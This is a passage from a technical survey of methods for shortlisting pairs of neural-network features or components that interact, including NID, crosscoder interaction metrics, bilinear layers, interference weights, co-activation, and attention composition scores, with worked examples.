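With both biases at −2, two of the three pairs reach the bound and the ranking is correct. In the second row, neuron 1 stays positive whichever inputs are ablated, so it behaves linearly and the top-ranked pair has no joint effect. With no biases, both neurons stay in their linear range and none of the pairs has a joint effect.

The minimum of the two weights works best for neurons that often cross their threshold. Tsang and colleagues analysed a ReLU neuron with no bias and two inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. They approximated its output with a quadratic function and found that the coefficient of the product x₁x₂ was always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight.

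Contributions that cancel also inflate the score. Tsang and colleagues give the example

ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − ReLU(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both neurons receive both inputs, so the input pair gets a high score, but the output is exactly linear. The paper considers exact cancellation unlikely in practice. But partial cancellation is enough to distort the ranking, because the formula adds the absolute values of contributions with opposite signs.

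These errors only add useless pairs to the shortlist. More seriously, NID can miss pairs of inputs that are first combined after the first hidden layer. Suppose one first-layer neuron depends only on x₁, another depends only on x₂, and a second-layer neuron computes the toy AND from those two neurons. The inputs share no first-layer neuron, so their score is 0, even though J = −1. Tsang and colleagues limited the method to the first layer for speed and left later layers to future work.

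In a transformer, two components can first interact in any later layer, so a researcher would have to score all the later MLP layers. The influence formula doesn't extend well to them. A signal can pass through each later block or around it, so the number of routes doubles with every block, and the formula adds up all the routes as if none cancelled. Attention is also a problem because the strength of the connection between two tokens depends on the input. Even for a single head, the bound Khemais computed from the weights alone was extremely loose.

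### Tests on known functions

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten artificial functions of ten inputs, for which the interacting pairs are known. They trained networks with four hidden layers on 10,000 examples of each function. These are the average AUCs for ranking the pairs:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| NID | 0.92 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 0.72 |
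| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 |

Additive Groves tests each pair separately by comparing tree models with and without an interaction. NID was orders of magnitude faster. Most of its lead in accuracy comes from one function, on which it scored 1.00 and Additive Groves scored 0.67. Without that function, the averages are 0.91 for NID and 0.90 for Additive Groves. The hierarchical lasso, the regression method that assumes heredity, did poorly partly because it looks for simple products, and many of these functions contain other kinds of interaction.

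The average AUC is 0.92 with or without the extra networks for single inputs, but these networks change the results on individual functions. On one function, they raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996, because without them the main network turned individual effects into false interactions. On another, they lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70. That function contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which the extra networks approximated as a sum of three parabolas, leaving little interaction for the main network to learn.

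In a larger test with 1,000 inputs and 950 interacting pairs among 499,500, NID reached an AUC of 0.984. This is less impressive than it looks because the interactions came from five groups of about 20 inputs, with every pair inside a group interacting, so all 950 pairs lie among at most 100 inputs. A method that only identified those 100 inputs and ranked their 4,950 pairs first, in random order, would score about 0.996. At an AUC of 0.984, an average of 8,000 non-interacting pairs rank above each interacting pair.

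NID also has a faster version for finding larger groups. At each neuron, it considers only the two inputs with the largest weights, then the top three, and so on. In a test with 200 inputs, 90% of the pairs it reported were correct, but it found only 21% of the true pairs. Shooter, a method that assumes interactions are products, found all the true pairs in this test, where that assumption was correct. A neuron with large weights on ten inputs can create 45 interacting pairs, but the fast version reports only one of them. Scoring every pair is therefore better for a shortlist, which needs high recall.

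It isn't clear how much the method depends on training the network with a regularization penalty, which a researcher studying an existing model can't redo. Tsang and colleagues compared six penalties, including L1 and L2, and the average AUCs were all between 0.93 and 0.95, so the type of penalty matters little. But they didn't include a network trained without a penalty in the comparison.

Correlated inputs cause another kind of error. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, x₁x₂ is nearly the same as x₁², so a network can fit the data about equally well with or without an interaction. Tsang and colleagues note that NID sometimes detects false interactions or misses real ones for this reason. These errors matter less when studying the network itself, because the aim is to find what it computes, not what is true of the data. But the weights still don't show which features occur together, so two features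 that are never active at once can get a high score.

### Adding activations for dictionary features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a similar score that includes activations. The score comes from studying how a crosscoder could help prove that a model performs well without running it on every example. Such a proof would be short if each feature passed through the network independently, so the error from assuming this measures how strongly features interact.

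For one token, feature j contributes

p_jk = u_j (W_in d_j)_k

to the total of MLP neuron k, where u_j is the feature's activation, d_j its direction in the residual stream and W_in the layer's reading weights. The neuron's output is ReLU(Σ_j p_jk + b_k), with b_k its bias. Now keep only the dominant feature i, the one with the largest |p_ik|, and approximate the output by ReLU(p_ik + b_k). The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input, so the error is at most the sum of |p_jk| over all the other features. Multiplying by the length of the neuron's writing weights, ‖W_out,k‖, turns this into a bound on the error in the residual stream. The share of the bound that belongs to feature j is its interaction with the dominant feature:

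I_k(i, j) = ‖W_out,k‖ |u_j (W_in d_j)_k| / N

where N is a normalising constant for the layer, based on the average size of the residual stream.

Since feature i is dominant, |p_jk| is the smaller of the two contributions, so the formula is NID's minimum rule applied to contributions on a real token instead of weights. By the same argument as before, |p_jk| is an upper bound on the joint effect of i and j on the neuron's output. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and −0.5 to a neuron with no bias. The first is dominant, and its interaction with the second is 2 before scaling. The neuron outputs 4.5 with all three present, 1.5 without the first, 2.5 without the second and 0 without either, so J is only −0.5.

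Pairs that don't include the dominant feature score zero at that neuron. With 20 active features, these are 171 of the 190 pairs, and some of them may act jointly. If three features contribute 3, 2 and 2 and the bias is −6, the output is 1, and removing either of the smaller features reduces it to 0. The two smaller features have J = −1, but the metric scores them zero. Taking the minimum for every active pair, not just those that include the dominant feature, would fix this with little extra computation.

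The metric can't be computed from the weights alone, because u_j and the dominant feature change from token to token. It needs the model's activations on a sample of text, but no separate run for each pair, so choosing pairs to test this way still takes little compute. Unlike NID's score, it gives no weight to pairs of features that are never active together.

#### Tests on a small language model

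The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the summed absolute contributions to a neuron, so the other features' contributions are too large to ignore in an ordinary crosscoder.

The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of non-dominant features. This raised the dominant share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. To test whether the dominant features now accounted for more of the model's performance, they removed all the others at each neuron of the second MLP layer and measured the model's loss. They reported this as recovered loss, which is 0 when the whole layer's output is zero and 1 when the model performs as well as the original. With a moderate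 penalty, the dominant features alone retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full crosscoder, compared with 10% for an unpenalised crosscoder.

With a stronger penalty, the crosscoder recovers less loss. In the same layer, the setting that gave an 80% dominant share recovered only half as much loss as the unpenalised crosscoder, even with all features present. Recovered loss was also much lower in later layers, falling from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

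Training can't remove interactions that the computation itself requires. For example, a network that adds numbers modulo a prime needs at least a sine and a cosine component at each neuron, and reconstruction broke down when the penalty pushed the dominant share above 60%. A penalised dictionary can therefore reduce the number of pairs to test only where the interactions come from the choice of features.

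To check the metric, the researchers also computed Shapley–Taylor indices, which average second differences over many orders of adding features. Removing features according to these indices gave results similar to removing them according to the metric. This comparison only tests which features matter at each neuron, so it doesn't show that the metric and the indices rank pairs in the same order. The indices also showed that the penalty moved the neurons' output from pair terms to single-feature terms. The time needed to compute the indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, while the time needed for the metric grows linearly.

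The highest-ranked pairs were mostly features with related uses. The first pair was a feature for "loved" and one for "liked", and the second was a feature for the comma before "Then" and one for the comma after "One day". Grouping all 1,536 features by their interactions gave 73 clusters. GPT-4o was given descriptions of up to five members of a cluster and of five other candidates, one of which belonged to the cluster. It picked the right candidate 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. So features that share neurons tend to have related meanings, but this isn't evidence that they act jointly, because two similar features may contribute to the same neuron additively.

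None of these experiments ablates the highest-ranked pairs and measures J on the model's output, so the recall of a shortlist based on the metric is unknown. A researcher could measure recall by testing every pair of active features on a few prompts and comparing J with the metric.

The proof that motivated the metric is also incomplete. The paper gives an explicit interaction term for MLP layers only, has an initial analysis of attention, and doesn't yet cover normalisation. The bound is informative within a single MLP layer, but over a whole model the errors grow too large for it to limit the loss usefully. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a pair can be excluded.

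### Layers with exact pair terms

The weights of an ordinary neuron don't show whether it will behave linearly on a given input. A bilinear layer avoids this problem because it is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function that usually acts on one of its two readings of the stream. Lee Sharkey suggested such layers for interpretability in 2023, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues tested them in image classifiers and language models in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

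If W and V are the reading weights, neuron k computes (w_k · x)(v_k · x). The layer's output along any chosen direction is then

y = xᵀQx

where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. If the input is a sum of features, x = Σ_i u_i d_i, the second difference gives

J_ij = −2 u_i u_j d_iᵀQd_j

The earlier example Ψ(z) = z² is a bilinear layer with one neuron, and the formula gives the same answer, −2 × 1 × 2 = −4. Contributions from different neurons keep their signs when they are added to form Q, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. J doesn't depend on the other features, because a quadratic function has no three-way terms. The weights determine the sign and strength of each interaction, and activations are needed only to find which features occur together and how strongly.

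Pearce and colleagues used this to find a small circuit in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. The circuit computes a feature they call "not-good". Input features for negation words such as "not" interacted strongly with features that promote negative words such as "bad", but neither kind had much effect on its own. The researchers read this AND pattern from the weights without testing any pair. They chose the example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such clear circuits are.

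The matrix Q can also make the search itself faster. Pearce and colleagues decompose it into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions v_m with strengths λ_m, so that

d_iᵀQd_j = Σ_m λ_m (v_m · d_i)(v_m · d_j)

If a few eigenvectors account for most of Q, a researcher needs only each feature's values on those eigenvectors, and features with large values on the same eigenvector are the candidate pairs. In three language models with up to 335 million parameters, approximations with two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation for most output features, counting only inputs where the feature was active. But the accuracy of the approximation depends on the dictionary. In the largest model, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59 when the sparse autoencoder was trained for 16 times as long, even though its reconstruction error hardly changed.

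#### Limits of exactness

The formula is exact for one layer's output, given the vector that enters the layer. Normalisation before the layer can add another interaction unless the researcher fixes its scale. The formula also doesn't cover interactions in later layers. The output of two stacked bilinear layers contains products of up to four features, and six layers allow products of up to 64, so pair terms alone don't describe the whole computation.

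Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extend the approach to whole transformers by also replacing the softmax in attention with a product of two linear patterns. The full set of coefficients would be far too large to write out, so they compute summaries of it layer by layer. These summaries measure how similar two networks are as functions, and they were used to detect a hidden trigger in an image classifier without any images that contained the trigger. Nobody has yet turned these calculations into a ranking of pairs across a deep model. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists only three substantive works that use such methods for interpretability, so there is little independent evidence of how well they work.

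#### What the change of architecture costs

Using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared them with SwiGLU, a gated MLP common in current models, in a model with about 30 million parameters. With the same amount of training data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321, and the SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear one. With the same training time, the losses were almost equal (1.337 and 1.336).

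*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes models with 500 million parameters in which both the MLPs and attention were bilinear. They needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, although the author's estimate, allowing for caveats, ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) describes bilinear layers as performing worse than SwiGLU in some settings and proposes a new activation function to close the gap. All of these models are small by current standards.

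An existing model can also be converted. SwiGLU applies the function t × sigmoid(βt) to one of its two readings, and this function becomes linear when β is 0. Pearce and colleagues gradually reduced β to 0 in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. The loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same fine-tuning without the change, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended. But conversion changes the weights as well as the activation function, so a pair that acts jointly in the converted model may not do so in the original. The converted model's exact coefficients are therefore another way to choose candidate pairs, which still need testing in the original model.

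## Closeness in the residual stream as a guide

Every component of a transformer writes to the same residual stream, so closeness there may help identify features that act jointly. Closeness can mean that two features write in similar directions, that the later one reads what the earlier one writes, or that both are active on the same inputs. These measures often disagree, and each relates differently to joint effects.

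### Angle, virtual weight and co-activation

Suppose feature i has activation u_i and writes u_i d_i to the residual stream, where d_i is a unit vector. A later feature j reads the stream along a direction r_j.

| Measure | Formula | What it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | cos θ = d_i · d_j | Whether later components that read one feature also read the other, so that the two can meet |
| Virtual weight | V_ij = r_j · d_i | Whether i feeds j |
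| Co-activation | N_ij = share of tokens on which u_i and u_j are both above zero | Whether the data can reveal a joint effect |

For two features, the curvature formula for two signals that meet becomes J = −u_i u_j d_iᵀH̄d_j. If the rest of the network were equally curved in every direction, H̄ would be a number h times the identity matrix and J would be −h u_i u_j cos θ, so the angle would be a good guide to the joint effect. In a trained network, the curvature depends on which directions later components read. Perpendicular features can therefore interact strongly, as in the earlier example Ψ = z₁z₂. Nearly parallel features have no joint effect if the later layers respond linearly to their shared direction.

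The virtual weight V_ij relates more directly to J. Feature i adds u_i V_ij to the total that determines j's activation. If j stays active without i, and each unit of j's activation raises the output by g_j, then i's input to j contributes −u_i V_ij g_j to J. When an attention head carries the signal between tokens, the product also includes the head's value and output weights and, on each input, scales with the amount of attention.

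### From edges to candidate pairs

A virtual weight is an edge from a source to a target, and a strong edge suggests two kinds of candidate pair. The source and target are a candidate because one feeds the other. Two sources with strong edges to the same target are a candidate because their signals meet at the target's threshold. If a and b both feed c, the minimum rule for shared neurons gives the score

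|g_c| × min(|u_a V_ac|, |u_b V_bc|)

Suppose a researcher has one dictionary of 16,384 features at each of two layers and keeps the 20 strongest edges into each target. At the speed assumed earlier, the tests would take this long:

| Candidates | All pairs | Time | Pairs from the strongest edges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and target | 268 million | 311 days | 327,680 | 9 hours |
| Two sources | 134 million | 155 days | At most 3.1 million | 3.6 days |

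This saving is useful only if the strongest edges are the ones that matter, and many large virtual weights have almost no effect.

### Why large virtual weights can be meaningless

A model that represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, and among 16,384 random directions, about 750,000 pairs would exceed 0.1 in magnitude by chance. The directions that later features read from are crowded too, so a feature's output reaches many unrelated features. An interference weight is a virtual weight that arises from this crowding and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

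Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The task only requires each feature to connect to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 weights are useful and the rest are interference, a by-product of the compression. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Retraining could therefore help identify interference, though it is rarely practical for a large model.

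Olah and colleagues then gave the network a harder task, in which 128 features had to pass through 16 dimensions and combine according to a sparse random matrix. The useful and interfering weights now overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. They present these results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of them.

### Interference in a trained transformer

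In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same problem in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so every path between nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's reconstruction error as a separate correction. They computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits, including those that pass through attention and those that set the attention scores.

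This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. They can't all vary independently, because changing one parameter changes many of them. Some connections therefore exist only as side effects of others.

#### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

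effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits, and Var_p is the same probability-weighted variance as in CoAx. For a weight w that connects a source with activation s directly to the logit of token t, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_t(1 − p_t)]

For example, suppose the source has an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens. A weight of 3 to a token whose probability is 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 2 to a token whose probability is 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.0042, more than 900 times as much, because raising a logit has little effect when the token remains very unlikely.

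Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight alone is ablated, so it is negative if the weight makes the predictions worse. Measuring helpfulness takes far more computation than measuring effectiveness, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers used 537 million tokens to estimate the effectiveness of every weight, but a billion to estimate the helpfulness of a sample of weights.

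#### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits instead goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so raising its logit can only lower the probability of the right answer. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "T" and "E", both plausible after "IN", at the top.

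Large weights are misleading in some cases but not in others. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favour the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of French words, but its largest weights favour Arabic script. Helpful and harmful weights appeared across the whole range of sizes.

A feature's largest inputs can be misleading. Consider a feature that responds to newlines. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. The most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and other non-newline whitespace. They keep the feature off at those tokens, where attention supplies a signal similar to the one at newlines. Ranking inputs by size alone would put position first and, if it ignored negative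 weights, would miss the whitespace inputs.

#### How many weights can be removed

Effectiveness identifies the most important weights better than size does, but it doesn't completely separate helpful weights from harmful ones. Both kinds are common at moderate effectiveness, and only helpful weights are found at the highest values. Within each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

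Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, from about 3.38. (A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms.) Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, which the paper rounds to 0.1. At every level of pruning, removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more. Raw size is therefore a poor filter for virtual weights, and a score that includes their effect on real data is much better.

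The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of original parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, but an estimated 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. A shortlist of only the strongest edges could therefore be much smaller than a complete description of the model.

#### What carries over to pairs

Effectiveness also matters more than helpfulness in a pair search, because J measures what the network computes, whether or not that computation improves the predictions. A harmful edge with a large effect still makes its source and target act jointly, so a researcher should keep it. The edge to "utions" is a poor candidate because its effect is tiny, not because it is harmful.

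The study doesn't measure J, and its model has only one MLP layer, so there are no edges between MLP features. The closest equivalent is its edges from tokens to features. These were generally less effective than edges to logits, but showed the same pattern of helpful and harmful weights. It is still unknown how well effectiveness would identify joint pairs in a deeper model.

### Cheaper scores

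Computing effectiveness becomes too expensive in large models, particularly for edges that end inside the network. Earlier Anthropic work on circuit tracing used expected residual attribution (ERA), which multiplies a virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens on which the target is active. A variant called TWERA gives more weight to tokens on which the target is more active:

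ERA_ij = V_ij E[u_i × 1(u_j > 0)]

TWERA_ij = V_ij E[u_i u_j] / E[u_j]

The term 1(u_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Consider three edges whose source and target each have a constant activation when they are active, with the source's equal to 2:

| Edge | V | Target active | Source active when target is | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1% of tokens | Never | 0 | 0 |
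| B | 0.5 | 1% of tokens | 80% of the time | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 10% of tokens | 10% of the time | 0.010 | 0.1 |

Edge A has the largest weight but never has any effect. ERA ranks C slightly above B because C's target is active more often. TWERA ranks B well above C because B's source usually contributes when its target is active. ERA is therefore better for finding pairs with a large average effect, and TWERA for finding pairs that matter on particular inputs.

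Both scores are zero if the source keeps the target off whenever the source is active. A component and its backup can be related in this way, since ablating the component may let the backup become active and compensate. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem for edges into features by calculating what the target's activation would be without the weight. With this correction, a version of expected attribution was quantitatively similar to effectiveness in their model.

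A learned score did much better on the harder toy problem. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every virtual weight an adjustable score. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the network's loss. This produces one ranking that works for shortlists of any length.

They recreated the toy network, except that they fixed the weights that compress the features. Their method and expected gradients, an existing method that averages gradients over partly ablated networks, both identified the useful weights far better than size, ERA, TWERA or the frequency of co-activation. The learned ranking had a further advantage when they kept only its top weights and ablated the rest together. For some numbers of weights kept, the reduced network had a lower loss than the complete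 one, because the method had ranked harmful weights last.

Arora and colleagues also criticise treating single-weight ablation as the ground truth in such comparisons, because it ignores interactions between weights and so underestimates the importance of weights that can replace each other.

Turner and colleagues expect little benefit from a better score, which seems to conflict with these results. The share of useful weights may explain the difference. In the toy problem, only about 205 of 16,384 virtual weights correspond to real connections, whereas nearly half of those in the trained transformer were helpful on average. A better ranking can't make a model sparse if a large share of its weights contribute. It could still improve the top of a shortlist, but nobody has compared these scores by how many joint pairs they find.

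### Why the angle is ambiguous

Two features may have similar directions because they are related or because the model has to fit in more features than it has dimensions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, call these structural and incidental interference. Features for the days of the week may share dimensions because the model represents their order, while features for marine biology and abstract algebra can share them because they are rarely active together. The size of the overlap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

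Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how overlap can be useful. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. If w_i is the direction for word i and f_i records whether the word is present, the reconstruction is

f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

where the sum covers all other words. When words occur independently, this sum is noise, and the network needs the ReLU and a negative bias b_i to suppress it. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur together. If their directions overlap, the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle for the same reason, since neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages.

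The angles also depend on the size of the network. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the same data, which had 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the directions reproduced the circle, so neighbouring features pointed in similar directions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. With 12, all the features were perpendicular. In the experiments on words, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favoured directions that reflected the correlations.

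Features can overlap usefully without having a joint effect. If "December" and "Christmas" each add to the same total and the total stays positive, their effects on the output add and J = 0. Opposite features can interact even if they overlap only to save space. Suppose two such features x and y are both 1 and the network reconstructs x as ReLU(x − y). The output is 1 if only y is removed, and 0 if both are present, only x is removed, or both are removed, so J = +1. The model can tolerate this error because the two features are rarely active together, which also means that few prompts would reveal it.

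Groups of features are also hard to see from pairwise angles. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The table of all dot products, WᵀW, contains this information, but the groups are obvious only if their members are listed together. The researchers instead use the matrix WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. Its eigenspaces are the plane and the line, with eigenvalues of 3/2 and 2.

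This could help a researcher choose groups to ablate, but sharing an eigenvalue doesn't prove that features interact. Two unrelated triangles in perpendicular planes would both have an eigenvalue of 3/2, so the method would place all six features in one space. The angle is therefore best used as a weak hint when a researcher has neither the later layers' reading weights nor activations on real text.

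### Features that are active together

Co-activation is most useful for excluding pairs. If two features in the same layer are never active together in a set of texts, J is zero on all of those texts. Counting co-activations requires one pass through the data and no ablations. Excluding pairs this way can also remove some of the most misleading edges. In another version of the toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of features that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. Earlier work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many virtual weights whose source and target were never active together across millions of tokens.

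If a pair is active together once per million tokens, we need about three million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. With 16 features active at a time, ten million tokens contain 1.2 billion co-activations, an average of nine for each pair in the dictionary. But co-activations are concentrated among related features, so many other pairs would have none. Ruling out pairs that never co-activate also applies only to the sampled texts and, because of dormant backups, is safe only within one layer.

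#### Frequency is not interaction

Ranking pairs by how often they occur together is much less reliable than excluding pairs that never do. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder that can represent interactions directly, by adding terms for pairs and triples of features to the usual sum of single-feature contributions. "Star" and "coffee" together can then contribute something that neither contributes alone, such as a direction for "Starbucks".

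Giving every pair its own vector would take too many parameters, so all pairs share a small number of interaction directions, typically 64. The strength of a pair is

P_ij = λ ‖C(a_i ∗ a_j)‖

where a_i and a_j are the features' values on the shared directions, ∗ multiplies them entry by entry, C converts the result into an activation vector and λ is a learned scale.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers compared these strengths with how often each pair was active together in a million web texts and found a correlation of 0.06. This suggests that a shortlist based on co-occurrence would be very different from one based on learned interactions. The covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's features had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, which is unsurprising because covariance measures how features vary together.

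But a low correlation doesn't show that the learned strengths are meaningful. About a million values on the shared directions determine the strengths of 134 million pairs, so a pair can have a high strength because both features use the same directions for other purposes. This is the same problem as with interference weights. Multiplying P_ij by the average product of the two activations would give a score similar to ERA, since it would be zero for pairs that are never active together.

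Koromilas and colleagues found non-negligible interaction strengths for 292,361 of the roughly 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features. GPT-4o mini then rated 70,000 pairs by how well the interaction matched a combination of the two features' meanings, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. Testing all 292,361 pairs by ablation would take about eight hours at the assumed speed.

The PolySAE paper also tested whether the features could steer the model. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to complete a prompt about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". On average, PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of 27 concepts. But the test added the two single-feature directions and left out the pair term, so it gives no direct evidence about the learned interactions. The interaction strengths also describe the activations at one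 layer, not what happens to the output when both features are ablated.

#### Groups of co-active features

Co-activation can also identify groups that affect the output. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts about countries, translations and verbs. They took the five most active features at each token and layer, and linked features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. After removing features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a unit.

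Usually only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect when ablated. For a prompt about China's capital, ablating the "China" group shifted the model's predictions to other capitals, and ablating the "capital city" group made country names more likely. The researchers then ablated the groups for the original question and amplified those for another. On the country prompts, this produced the other question's answer in 96% of cases when they changed the country, 93% when they changed the type of fact and 90% when they changed both. Using only the most influential feature from each group lowered these rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. For verbs, changing both parts worked in only 19% of cases.

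The groups were mostly specific. Ablating the groups for countries left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Ablating the groups for verbs reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% across the three tasks. The researchers chose and combined the groups partly by hand, and picked different rules for different tasks, so the method doesn't yet build a shortlist automatically.

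The links within a group also do not establish joint effects. Each prompt has only a few dozen tokens, and two features that are active only at the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1. Features in adjacent layers may represent the same signal, carried forward by the residual stream, in which case a negative J would not indicate a new computation.

Pairs of groups may be better candidates than the individual links. The "China" and "capital city" groups supply different information, and the answer depends on both. Whenever Deng and colleagues ablated such groups together, they also amplified others, so J can't be calculated from their results. Measuring it would take one more ablation per prompt, with both groups removed and nothing amplified.

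## Attention wiring as a guide

An attention head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value weights, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways. The weights show how strong each influence can be, so they could help narrow the search for pairs of heads that act jointly. For pairs of features, the attention score gives more direct information, because it is a sum with a separate term for every pair.

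### How one head reads another

At each token, an attention head computes a query with weights W_Q, a key with W_K and a value with W_V. Its attention score for a token is the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key, divided by the square root of the head's width. A softmax turns the scores of all available tokens into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the tokens' values using these weights, multiplies the result by W_O and adds it to the residual stream.

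An earlier head's output can enter the query, key or value of a later head. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition. The first two change where the later head attends, and the third changes what it copies.

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, are the best-known case of K-composition. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. At "Sally", a previous-token head writes the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head's query matches the key containing that information, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it. Without the previous-token head, the induction head has no such key to match. If no other head can replace either one, their joint effect is negative, as for any two components in series.

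### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues measure each route with a ratio of matrix norms:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W = W_O W_V maps what the earlier head reads to what it writes. R is the later head's W_QK = W_QᵀW_K for K-composition, the transpose of W_QK for Q-composition, and the later head's W_O W_V for V-composition. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes. It is 1 only if the earlier head writes in a single direction and the later head reads only from that direction.

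For example, suppose a stream has two dimensions, and an earlier head writes to the first with strength 3 and to the second with strength 1, so ‖W‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16. One later head reads only the first dimension and another only the second, each with strength 1.

| | Reads dimension 1 | Reads dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ‖RW‖ | 3 | 1 |
| ‖R‖ ‖W‖ | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Composition score | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The first later head scores three times as high as the second, but it may be the wrong one to shortlist. Suppose the earlier head writes the same value along dimension 1 on every token, and its output varies only along dimension 2. Mean ablation then leaves dimension 1 unchanged, so the earlier head has no joint effect with the first later head, which reads that dimension. Only the second later head receives input from the earlier head that varies across tokens.

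Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives an identity that explains this behaviour:

C² = Σ p_k q_ℓ cos²θ_kℓ

The reader and the writer each have a set of principal directions. The share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th direction is p_k, the share of the writer's on its ℓ-th direction is q_ℓ, and the angle between these directions is θ_kℓ. A few directions with large weights can dominate the score. If many heads write and read strongly along the same direction, all their pairs score highly, whatever else the heads do.

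Such directions can still carry important information. Wang added up the reading and writing weights of all of a model's heads, took the ten directions they shared most strongly, and kept the two most aligned with token position relative to token identity. Deleting these two directions from the stream removed 82% to 96% of the ability to copy repeated text in six models, whereas deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, so it damaged much more than copying. A high score along a shared direction may therefore reflect real communication, but it doesn't identify a specific pair.

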